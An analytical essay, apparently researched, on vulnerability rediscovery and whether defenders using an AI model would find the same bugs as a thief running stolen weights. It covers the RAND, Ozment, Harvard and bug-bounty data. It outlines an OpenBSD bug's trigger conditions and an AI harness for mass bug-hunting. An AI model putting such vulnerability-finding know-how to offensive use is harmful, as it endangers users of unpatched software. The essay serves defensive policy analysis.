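# Vulnerability rediscovery: would defenders' AI find the same bugs as a thief running a stolen model?

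## What vulnerability rediscovery is and why it matters when a model is stolen

Vulnerability rediscovery happens when two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker can use to break a program's security. "Bug" is the broader term for any defect, dangerous or not. The best-known case of rediscovery is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web relies on for encryption. The flaw went unnoticed for about three years until Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014 (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). Security researchers also call rediscovery a "bug collision", but Herr and colleagues use that term only for the moment when a flaw that one party knew privately becomes public.

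Two parties can know about the same software vulnerability without knowing about each other. If one of them reports it and the software's maker fixes it, the other can no longer use it. How much a defender gains by finding and fixing flaws therefore depends on how often an attacker would have found the same ones. For about two decades this question was about human researchers and spies, but it now also applies to AI models, because the defender and the attacker could be running the same one.

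### The life of one vulnerability

In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, added a networking feature that lets a receiving computer report to the sender which stretches of data have arrived. It kept a list of the gaps in the received data. When an acknowledgement came in, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, a bug that did almost no harm on its own.

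A second bug further down caused a crash when a single acknowledgement deleted the only gap on the list and also added a new one, because the system then tried to write through a pointer that no longer pointed anywhere. To trigger this, the start of the range had to be both at or below the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. Both conditions could hold only because the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around, so both comparisons come out true if the start is roughly 2^31 away from the real data. The system didn't check the start, so an attacker could set it to such a value and crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections.

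In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how a model built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, found a software flaw that had survived for 27 years. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. It remained a zero-day after the model found it, for as long as Anthropic kept the finding to itself.

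The model searched using a harness, which is software that splits up the code, prompts the model and checks its findings. Anthropic's simple harness put the program in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to grade each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. It then assigned a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the most promising, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security hole. Each copy read the code, guessed at flaws, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported either a bug with a working demonstration or that it had found none. Finally, another copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention. About a thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

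Carlini and colleagues call each of these attempts a run. A larger unit is more useful for comparing searchers, so here a run means one complete search of a codebase by a model under fixed settings. They gave each copy of the model its own file to make the copies less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. They evidently expected that copies of one model would otherwise keep searching the same places.

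Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to the maintainers, and they patched it. Reporting flaws takes longer than finding them. Human reviewers check the most serious findings before Anthropic sends them out, and in April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Machines then stay exposed until their users install the fix.

Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number in a shared catalogue, so people can check whether they are talking about the same flaw. For example, CVE-2011-1196 is a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. A member of the Chrome community who goes by SkyLined found it on February 3, 2011, and David Westin of Microsoft found it independently eleven days later. Herr and colleagues counted rediscoveries from records like this one. They acknowledge that this method misses people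 who find a flaw but don't disclose it.

### Keep it or report it

The argument over rediscovery began with intelligence agencies, which are the most likely to keep a vulnerability secret. An agency that holds a zero-day can use it to break into an adversary's computers, or it can tell the software's maker and lose most of its use. Buchanan explains in *Nobody But Us* that this choice is hard because everybody runs the same software. If the United States leaves a hole in Windows open to spy on a foreign military, the same hole stays open in much of the US government.

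The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies weigh whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. In *Heartbleed* (2014), Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions he wanted answered before an agency could withhold a flaw. They include how much critical infrastructure uses the vulnerable system, how much harm an enemy could do, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and "How likely is it that someone else will discover the vulnerability?"

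A flaw that no rival can find or exploit is called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". According to *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016), the National Security Agency (NSA) tries to work out whether anyone else could find a given flaw, and takes this into account when deciding whether to report it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. This example is rather favourable to secrecy, because a rival might know about the weakness and still lack the machines to exploit it. A rival who finds an ordinary software flaw may need little else, so the case for keeping such a flaw secret depends entirely on nobody else finding it.

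People therefore wanted to measure how often rediscovery happens. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Clary thought a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed that way because it put the risk of rediscovery at under 6% a year. A low rate would also mean that fixing a flaw takes little away from attackers, since they would rarely hold the same one. Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that finding and patching vulnerabilities had little long-term value, and early measurements of rediscovery were partly a reply to that argument.

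Clary also raised the risk that someone steals the flaws, which rediscovery rates don't measure. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole hacking tools from the NSA and published them. Other people then used the leaked material in WannaCry and NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) treats both as examples of what stockpiling puts at risk. The leak also gave limited evidence about rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that it included five serious vulnerabilities, and that an outside party had already found and used one of them, which the maker had then patched. That is a rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock those five were.

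### Stealing the searcher

Stealing an AI model means copying its weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model on any code they like, outside the developer's controls.

An agency that loses a stockpile, as in the Shadow Brokers case, can in principle go through its own files and report every flaw in them, but a company that loses a model has no such list because the thief has not searched yet. Defenders can run the same model over the same code, fix what it finds, and hope that the thief's copy finds the same flaws. At best, every flaw the thief finds will already have a fix, but at worst, the code has so many flaws that each search finds a different few.

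A defender facing a stolen model wants rediscovery to be as common as possible, whereas an agency with a secret flaw wants it to be rare.

A defender and a thief with the same model weights count as independent discoverers under the test Herr and colleagues use, which is whether the parties are separate. They applied it to fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. If two parties find the same flaw with the same fuzzer, that is rediscovery, but it doesn't count if Google's own fuzzing system finds a flaw twice. Sharing a model should make the defender and the thief more likely to find the same flaws.

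How often a thief and a defender would find the same bugs is an empirical question. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes an attacker's arsenal as the vulnerabilities it has found minus those the defender has also found. When searching depended on scarce human labour, each side covered a small part of the available code, so they seldom found the same vulnerabilities and the attacker kept most of its arsenal. Chauvin expects AI to change this by searching far more densely, and guesses that an attacker and a defender using the same model on the same code would get quite correlated results. That guess is reasonable, but the overlap could be reduced because a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next and the thief can choose a different harness.

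The question became pressing on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, generally available. Instead, it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their code first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

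Finding flaws was only part of the reason. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in June, and in October moved its members into a new scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with Buchanan (who advises Anthropic) and the former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer, describes the project as an attempt at a private-sector VEP. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the government's own VEP.

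The plan depends on defenders having a head start. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026), formerly the NSA's head of cybersecurity, estimated that it would last eighteen months at most before adversaries had the same capabilities. A thief with the weights would have them immediately, and defenders would have only the protection that their searches and repairs had already provided. Joyce also pointed out that much software, from industrial controllers to municipal systems, would get no review under the programme. Defenders cannot already have found the thief's bugs in software they never searched, however consistently the model finds the same ones.

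### Ten bugs and several percentages

People who ask "how often do two searchers find the same bug?" may mean any of three quantities. The rediscovery rate is the share of a given set of vulnerabilities that others find within a stated period. Overlap is the share of one searcher's finds that another searcher also finds. The number of leftover bugs is how many vulnerabilities the thief finds that the defender does not.

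In an invented example, a codebase contains exactly ten vulnerabilities, numbered 1 to 10. The defender's search finds bugs 1 to 8 and the thief's finds bugs 5 to 9, so both find bugs 5 to 8. Neither finds bug 10.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the defender's finds that the thief also finds | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Share of the thief's finds that the defender also finds | 4 of 5 | 80% |
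| Share of all bugs on either list that are on both | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Share of all bugs in the code that are on both lists | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Leftover bugs | 5 minus 4 | 1 |

All four percentages are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline. The last one can't be calculated in practice, because nobody knows how many bugs a real codebase contains.

A rediscovery rate also depends on the time period it covers. If the thief finds bugs 5 and 6 in the first month and the other three in the second, the rediscovery rate for the defender's list is 25% after one month and 50% after two. Herr and colleagues divide the number of records that have a duplicate by the total number of records, which here gives 4 of 9, or 44%. If ten more people then report bug 5, their rate stays the same, because they count each rediscovered flaw only once.

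To judge the risk from a stolen model, the defender should measure overlap as a share of the thief's list. Suppose the defender in the example keeps searching and also finds bugs 9 and 10. The thief now matches 5 of the defender's 10 finds, which is still 50%. But the overlap as a share of the thief's list rises from 80% to 100%, and the number of leftover bugs falls from one to zero. Someone who looked only at the first row of the table would wrongly conclude that the extra search had achieved nothing.

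When the lists are long, even a high overlap can leave a thief with many vulnerabilities to use. If the defender finds 95% of the vulnerabilities on a thief's list of 1,000, 50 remain, and an attack may need only one good one. This count also assumes that users have installed fixes for every vulnerability the defender found.

The published figures for human researchers also use different denominators. Herr and colleagues divide by every known record, so their rate belongs in the third row. RAND starts with the flaws that one private group had turned into working exploits and counts how many later became public. Its rate is close to the second row, the share of an attacker's list that other people also find.

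## How long secret vulnerabilities stay secret: the RAND study

RAND's figure of under 6% a year comes from a private group's stock of exploits, which outsiders almost never see. An exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to break into a system. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits collected between 2002 and 2016 by the group, which they call BUSBY to keep it anonymous. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its stock is a plausible stand-in for what an intelligence agency holds.

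The exploits attack software from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55 exploits) and Linux (39). RAND did not receive another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive.

### Dead, alive and in between

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and notes. For each flaw, they recorded its "birth", when a researcher had found it and judged it worth writing an exploit for, and its "death", when an outsider had made it public. To look for deaths, they spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web and public vulnerability databases for function names and other strings specific to it. They leaned towards calling a flaw dead, and counted it as dead even if someone had only described it on a mailing list as an ordinary error and nobody there had noticed the security problem.

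| Status | Exploits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | No public sign of the flaw, which is still in current software |
| Immortal | 13 | Still secret, in software that nobody maintains, so no fix will come |
| Security patch | 69 | An outsider found the flaw, and an advisory or fix exists |
| Publicly shared | 6 | An outsider described the flaw without recognizing the danger |
| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | The group disclosed the flaw itself |
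| Code refactor | 21 | The maker rewrote the code and removed the flaw unknowingly |
| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts couldn't tell |

Ablon and Bogart's 40% figure for the whole 14 years counts the 83 of 207 flaws that were patched, shared or disclosed by BUSBY itself. Other people may not have found the eight that BUSBY disclosed. Without those, the share is 75 of 207, or 36%. That may be slightly too low, since BUSBY sometimes disclosed a flaw because it expected someone else to find it soon.

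An exploit that chains several flaws also counted as dead once outsiders had found any one of them. This makes exploits look shorter-lived than the individual flaws inside them.

### Estimating a lifespan

Averaging the ages of the dead flaws would give too short a lifespan, because it leaves out the flaws that were still secret when the data ended. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Ablon and Bogart used the standard medical solution, survival analysis, which counts each surviving flaw for as long as it was observed and then drops it from the calculation. They applied it to the 127 flaws that had a known birth date and were either still secret or had been exposed by an outsider.

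In the first year after birth, outsiders made 26 of the 127 flaws public. Five more dropped out because BUSBY had found them less than a year before the data ended. Allowing for those five, the first-year survival rate is 79.1%. Of the 96 flaws that entered the second year, 10 died and seven dropped out, for a survival rate of 89.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives a 71% chance of lasting two years. For their main curve, Ablon and Bogart used Kaplan-Meier estimation, which does this calculation at every death instead of once a year.

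By this method, a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The last figure is fragile because only three flaws were still under observation at the start of the tenth year, and the estimated share still secret fell below 25% when one of them became public.

Ablon and Bogart needed a further assumption to estimate the average of 6.9 years, because an average depends on the whole survival curve and theirs never reached zero. Some flaws were still secret at the end of the study. They therefore fitted an exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a flaw that is still secret runs the same risk of discovery however old it is. The best fit was a hazard of 0.145 a year, which gives an average life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. The curve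 fits the early period rather badly, since it implies that 13.5% of flaws are discovered in their first year, when about 21% were.

The RAND study also looked for traits that would predict how long a flaw stays secret. It compared types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and ways of getting into the target, and found no statistically significant differences. Flaws lasted an estimated 6.5 years in open-source software and 6.9 in closed. Linux flaws seemed to last longer than Windows ones (8.6 years against 6.4), but the margins of error overlap widely. Only 63 of the flaws had stopped being secret, and they were split among many categories, so the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Still, the results gave an agency no simple rule for guessing which of its secret flaws a rival would find.

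### Three figures that don't fit together

The study's figures conflict if they describe the same yearly chance of discovery. If 5.7% of the surviving flaws became public every year, 56% would be public after 14 years (1 − 0.943^14). With a constant hazard of 0.145 per year, 87% would be (1 − e^(−0.145 × 14)).

| | Public after 1 year | Public after 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 5.7% a year | 5.7% | 56% |
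| Constant hazard of 0.145 a year | 13.5% | 87% |
| Reported by Ablon and Bogart | 21% in the survival data, 5.7% in the headline | 40% |

The 40% is low partly because most of the 207 flaws were observed for much less than 14 years. BUSBY found more than half of them in 2009 or later, so those had at most about seven years to become public. The survival data cover 127 flaws, and 63 deaths at a hazard of 0.145 a year imply about 434 years of observation, an average of 3.4 years per flaw. The 40% is also a share of all 207 flaws, including the immortal, rewritten and uncertain ones. Among the 127 in the survival data, half had died.

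The 5.7% is a different measure, the median share of a stock of secret flaws that outsiders make public in a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a set of conference slides by Ablon with the same title as the report, sets out the procedure. A hypothetical agency adds new flaws to its stock during the year. At the end of the year, it counts the flaws that outsiders have made public, discards them and keeps the rest. The number discarded as a share of the stock gives the percentage for that year.

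This procedure gives a lower number than following each flaw from its birth. In a typical year, about 17% of the stock was of uncertain status, about 12% was immortal, and about another 12% was already gone from current code. These flaws enlarge the stock without adding deaths. If the stock included only that year's deaths and the living flaws, the typical year's rate would be roughly 11%. A flaw that BUSBY found in December also counts fully towards that year's stock, although outsiders had only a few weeks to find it. Bad years also have little effect on a median, and there must have been some, because the standard deviation (6.8 percentage points) is larger than the median.

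The 0.87% figure for 90 days is even easier to misread. Often no flaws become public in a short window, which pulls the median towards zero. The median for 30-day windows is exactly zero, though outsiders were plainly finding flaws throughout. At a constant hazard of 0.145 per year, 3.5% of flaws would become public in 90 days, about four times the published figure.

Commentators nonetheless took the headline figures as the risk to a single flaw. CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* gave 5.7% as the yearly chance that someone else would find and disclose a hoarded zero-day, and Clary read the 90-day figure as the risk in a flaw's first ninety days. The survival data point to a much higher risk for a newly found flaw. The 21% is probably too high, since it leaves out flaws that stayed secret until the code changed or support ended. But even if all 58 immortal, rewritten and uncertain flaws had survived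 their first year, the first-year risk would be 26 deaths among 185 flaws, or 14%, more than twice the 5.7% figure.

### Public finds and secret finds

The agencies in the disclosure debate wanted to know how often a rival secretly holds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart couldn't measure that because they had a list from one private group, BUSBY, and none from a rival. They compared BUSBY's flaws with publicly known ones and assumed that secret rivals would behave somewhat like public researchers, an assumption they call weak. Ablon told CyberScoop that a foreign state could have held any of the "living" flaws and been using it covertly.

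The true overlap between two secret holders could therefore be higher than the public figure. Two offensive teams may want the same kinds of flaw and use similar methods to find them, while public researchers rely more on automated testing, which tends to find different bugs. Some public researchers also keep flaws to themselves, perhaps to save them for a hacking contest or because they dislike dealing with the vendor.

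It could also be lower. Ablon and Bogart gathered estimates that at least ten times as many people search for flaws to report as to keep secret. An offensive team also has little reason to keep searching a product once it has a few ways in, so two such teams can easily end up with different flaws. One team said that others found its flaws less than once a year. Clary adds that American agencies and their foreign rivals may search quite different software.

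Some of the flaws that became public may have been caught in use rather than discovered independently. According to Errata Security (2017), the US government uses almost all the flaws it buys within six months. Each use gives the victim a chance to catch the exploit and report the flaw, and Ablon and Bogart would have had no reliable way to tell this from a second discovery. The exploit developers they interviewed didn't believe this had happened to their own flaws, but developers seldom learn what customers do with an exploit.

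This limit matters less for a stolen model than for an intelligence agency, because the defenders are among the people who publish and patch vulnerabilities.

### One supplier's habits

BUSBY's list includes only flaws that somebody thought worth turning into an exploit, in products that customers wanted to break into. Three of the group's 23 researchers accounted for 92 of the exploits. One of them worked only on Linux, and about half of that researcher's flaws had died. Another had twice as many dead flaws as living ones. A different mix of researchers could have produced a different average. If the missing 20 to 30 exploits were left out because customers still depended on them, they were probably still secret, and their absence makes the flaws' lives look shorter.

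The nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outside researchers did worse. Seven of them died, at an average age of 521 days. Logan Brown, chief executive of the zero-day seller Exodus Intelligence, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience exploits lasted about one year on average and three at most. His average is far below RAND's interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years, which covers chance variation within BUSBY's data but not differences between suppliers. Brown's impression may be skewed towards short lives, because a seller notices the flaws that die. It is still a reason not to assume that RAND's figure of seven years applies everywhere.

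A writer on the security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) found RAND's low rate convincing, saying that 5% a year matched every vulnerability researcher's "gut feeling" and that 20% would look like a mistake in the data. Gut feeling is weak support, because researchers don't hear about secret rediscoveries either. The writer also pointed out that nobody can check RAND's data, which remain private. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates in public records and arrived at 12.7%.

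### A few thousand searchers

The study describes a period when very few people were looking for vulnerabilities. Estimates of the number of top-tier researchers worldwide ranged from 300 to 3,000. One exploit company told Ablon and Bogart that it took about a month on average to find a usable flaw. Once a flaw was found, BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build the exploit. Ablon and Bogart put the labour cost of one exploit at about $30,000. With so few people searching so much software, any one searcher had a tiny chance of reporting a given flaw, known as the detection probability.

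AI changes those quantities. Anthropic's whole search of OpenBSD cost less than the labour for one such exploit, though a finding is far short of a finished exploit. If searching became ten times as intense and the hazard rose in proportion, from 0.145 to 1.45 a year, the share of a secret stock that became public within a year would rise from 13.5% to 77%. This assumes that the extra searchers look in the same places and can find the same flaws, which is the point in doubt. But it shows that a rate from 2002 to 2016 is a poor guide to a period with far more searching.

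BUSBY's data show no clear trend to extrapolate. Ablon and Bogart write in their summary that outsiders found post-2008 flaws faster than earlier ones, as one would expect once companies began paying outsiders for bug reports. But in their analysis they say that from 2008 on, a number of flaws lived longer.

The RAND study offers two explanations for the low rediscovery rate, which could both be true. Flaws may be very hard to find, or software may contain so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. For human researchers in 2017, either explanation supported keeping a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities. The difference matters once both sides can search much harder, because the defender's fixes can leave a thief with nothing to exploit only if flaws are few.

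Ablon and Bogart compared people with different training, tools and targets, whereas a thief and a defender could be running copies of the same model. The closest cases in their data are two accidental repeats within BUSBY. One researcher built three exploits and learned only from a public advisory that they all used the same flaw. Another exploited one flaw twice, three years apart, in the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of a system. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a searcher is rather likely to find the same flaws again.

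However, people who looked in the right place did not always find the flaw. For 24 of BUSBY's exploits, someone else had found a different flaw in nearly the same stretch of code. Outsiders eventually found and patched BUSBY's flaw in 13 of those cases. In nine others, it was still publicly unknown when the data ended, even though the neighbouring flaw had already been fixed.

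## How often public researchers collide: disclosure records and bug bounties

Most estimates of rediscovery come from bug trackers and security bulletins, because spies don't leave records of the flaws they find. An early estimate came out of a debate about whether anyone should be looking for flaws at all. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that reporting a flaw may well cause more break-ins than it prevents.

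### The case against looking

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they can attack the many users who take months to install the fix. Rescorla called the damage from these attacks C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly, that does extra damage, C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and the public attacks start anyway.

A researcher who has just found a flaw can report it or keep quiet. Reporting costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs C_priv + C_pub, but only if an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

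p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p has to be more than 50%. If they do a quarter as much, p has to be more than 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that anyone finds a particular flaw is then the number found divided by the number that exist. Nobody knows how many exist, but if finding flaws left noticeably fewer to find, discoveries in a program should slow down as it ages. Rescorla looked for a slowdown in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no clear slowdown. The pooled data on 1,391 flaws did show one, with a half-life of about 2.5 years, but he thought the data exaggerated it because recent programs hadn't been around long enough to have old flaws.

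If the rate of discovery doesn't slow, the supply of flaws is effectively endless, the chance that someone else finds a given one is close to zero, and reporting only does harm. The pooled data make a much better case for reporting. The curve fitted to them gives flaws an average lifetime of 48.6 months, which implies a 22% chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year (1 − e^(−12/48.6)). Rescorla still opposed reporting, because damage later is better than damage now. For reporting to be worthwhile, an attacker's discovery would have to do 12% more damage than a researcher's at a discount rate of 3% a year, or 52% more at a rate of 12%. He doubted that it would, partly because he had seen an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month.

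That month looks far too short compared with the lifespans in the RAND study, although outsiders don't know how heavily BUSBY's customers used the flaws. Rescorla also admitted that the assumption that flaws are found in random order is doubtful. He thought people might keep finding a few obvious flaws while hardly reducing the large number that remained.

### Fourteen Microsoft flaws

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment's 2005 reply, traced 39 flaws in an old version of OpenBSD back through its source code and fitted ten statistical models to the dates the flaws were discovered. The two models that fitted acceptably gave estimates of about 4 and about 11 remaining flaws, which would mean that hunting does use up the supply. Ozment's later work, with more data, weakened this half of the reply by finding that the decline in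 the discovery rate started later and was slower.

Ozment's evidence on rediscovery came from Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one finder. The bulletins for 2002 to 2004 cover 288 flaws, and Microsoft named a finder for 182 of them. Ozment read the finders' own reports and emailed the finders to check who had worked together. He counted 14 flaws, or 7.7% of the 182, that two or three people had found independently.

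The count stops when Microsoft releases its patch, usually within three months, because researchers have little reason to report a flaw after that. Microsoft took longer than usual to patch the 14 rediscovered flaws, a median of about 110 days. One took 758 days, and an independent report of it arrived more than two years after the original. If Microsoft had patched everything in a week, Ozment would probably have found almost no rediscovery, even though the flaws would have been just as easy to find.

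So Ozment was right that rediscovery is too common to ignore. But his 7.7% over a few months is far below the 50% or 80% in Rescorla's inequality, and he didn't measure the two kinds of damage. He also couldn't count attackers who found the same flaws, since they don't report them to Microsoft.

### The Harvard count

Herr and colleagues had far more data, with 2,679 flaws from the records of four products. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, plus medium ones for OpenSSL, which had few. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. By that measure, 340 flaws (12.7%) were rediscovered: 195 of 1,798 in Chrome (10.8%), 66 of 472 in Firefox (14.0%), 77 of 352 in Android (21.9%) and 2 of 57 in OpenSSL (3.5%).

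The OpenSSL figure is close to worthless. It leaves out even Heartbleed, because OpenSSL's own page credits only one of the two finders.

Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw also takes judgment. Chrome's tracker listed two duplicates for one flaw in how the browser handles a text form. Herr and colleagues excluded both, because one concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the other.

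The paper reports that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month and 10.2% within a year. The Android claim is less certain because the report dates are only accurate to the month. Only 20 of the 77 second reports came in the same month as the first, and an earlier version of the paper gives the one-month Android rate, 13.9%, as the rate within 60 days.

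Repeat reports of a flaw stop when its fix comes out, so a lack of later reports doesn't show that a flaw is fairly safe once it has survived a month. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, put the average patching time at 81 days for flaws in stable releases of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Most flaws are therefore patched before anyone has had a full year to report them again.

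### What changed after July

In the version published in July 2017, Herr and colleagues used more than 4,300 flaws and estimated rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. Dave Aitel, head of the security firm Immunity, objected that many of the flaws seemed to come from fuzzing, according to CyberScoop's *Study*. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) conceded in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had trusted the "duplicate" label in Chromium's tracker. Google's fuzzing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others came from the same person reporting a flaw more than once.

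Conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017), *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, show 108 rediscoveries among 1,739 Chrome flaws, or 6.2%. The October paper reports 195 among 1,798, or 10.8%. Both counts come from hand-checked passes through the same tracker, yet the two rates differ by more than Ozment's rate differs from RAND's 5.7%. The October paper is the better source, but its rate is approximate.

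The July paper also claimed that up to a third of the zero-days seen in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and other people had rediscovered. Herr and Schneier started with an estimate that the government kept 50 to 250 flaws a year, applied their rediscovery rate, and halved the result on the assumption that half of the rediscovered flaws would be unusable or in friendly hands. At a rate of 15%, that leaves between 4 and 19 flaws, or 7% to 35% of the 54 zero-days that the security company Symantec counted in 2015.

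The range of 50 to 250 does not apply to 2015. Healey (2016) gave it for the years before 2014, when the NSA largely decided for itself what to keep. For the period after the White House took over the process, which includes 2015, he estimated fewer than ten a year and a total stock in the dozens. The total stock is arguably the better starting point, since people can rediscover old flaws as well as new ones. If the stock was 60 flaws, the revised rate of 12.7%, halved as before, gives about four, or 7% of the 54. Even at Android's rate, the share is only 12%.

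All of this still assumes that an agency's flaws get rediscovered as often as ordinary browser bugs, and no public evidence supports that. Herr and Schneier called the calculation a thought experiment at best, and the October version leaves it out.

### Duplicates in bounty programmes

Companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The first person to report a flaw normally gets the money, so the companies have to keep track of duplicates.

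Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied the Chrome and Firefox bug bounties. Greenberg (2013), in *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*, reports that over about three years Chrome paid 501 rewards and Firefox 190, and that each program cost a little under $600,000. Herr and colleagues at Harvard cite the 2013 study's rediscovery rate for Chrome as 4.6%, less than half the rate they later found in the same browser.

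*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) counted 17,826 original Chromium reports and 3,343 duplicates. Atefi and colleagues later extended the data to September 2022 and added Firefox. Duplicates made up 15% of all valid reports for Chromium and 21% for Firefox. But only 8.6% of the flaws in stable Chromium releases, and 9.3% of those in Firefox, were rediscovered.

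Those percentages are compatible because several people can report the same flaw. If 9 out of 100 flaws each receive two duplicate reports, the rediscovery rate is 9%, but 18 of the 118 reports, or 15%, are duplicates. A company's high duplicate rate may therefore come from many people reporting one obvious bug.

In 2017 Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, gave Herr and colleagues its own rediscovery rates, which were 16.9% for its most serious tier of flaws, 28.1% for the second and 25.8% for the third. Herr and colleagues took this as a sign that their own rates, based on serious flaws, were too low for flaws in general. But Sivagnanam and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Chromium, where critical flaws were the most likely to be rediscovered. Bugcrowd's figures mix many companies' products and the Chromium ones come from a single project, so it isn't clear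 that severity itself causes either pattern.

### Why people keep finding the same ones

Researchers collide partly because they share tools. Two people who run the same fuzzer on the same program will tend to get the same crashes. Aitel saw this as a defect in the Harvard data, since a skilled attacker may look for flaws that fuzzers miss. Herr and colleagues replied that attackers can download fuzzers too. Both points are fair, and they imply that attackers who use fuzzers will find more of the same bugs as public researchers than attackers who look for flaws fuzzers miss.

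Some flaws are much easier to find than others. About 20% of the rediscovered Chrome flaws had more than one duplicate report, and one flaw in the Harvard data had eleven. If duplicates had arrived at random, at the same rate for every Chrome flaw, only about 6% of the rediscovered flaws would have had more than one. Slow patches may explain part of the difference, since they left some flaws open to reports for longer, but the result still fits poorly with Rescorla's idea that people find flaws in random order.

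Rediscovery can also rise when many researchers look for the same kind of flaw at once. Ozment noted that when someone discovers a new type of flaw, others look for more examples, and he counted 22 flaws in graphics libraries published between August and October 2004. A similar rush probably raised the Android rate. Its data start in July 2015, when the security firm Zimperium publicised Stagefright, a set of flaws that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Many researchers then searched the same media code, and one related flaw was rediscovered twice.

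New code may attract duplicates because its flaws are easier to find. In Chromium's development versions, 4.3% of flaws had a second finder, even though only 198 outsiders were reporting flaws there and fixes took just 12 days on average. The stable versions had 1,297 outside reporters and almost seven times as long for a duplicate to come in, but the rate was only twice as high.

Some duplicates aren't independent finds. A person who reports a flaw that is already public may have read about it. A hint can also be enough to lead someone to a flaw. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers who found a run of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, and anyone watching them would have known where to look. Some bounty hunters also submit the same flaw under several names.

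Other record-keeping habits hide rediscoveries. Companies often don't record the flaws their own staff find and fix, so a later outside report looks like the first. Google had already found one Chrome flaw internally, but it entered the Harvard count only because two outsiders had also reported it.

### Squaring this with RAND

| Study | Flaws counted | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with a named finder, 2002–2004, until the patch | 7.7% |
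| Finifter and colleagues | Chrome flaws, from a study of its reward programme | 4.6% |
| Herr and colleagues | Serious flaws in four products, 2009–2017, until the patch | 12.7% |
| Bugcrowd, 2017 | Most serious tier of reports from its programmes | 16.9% |
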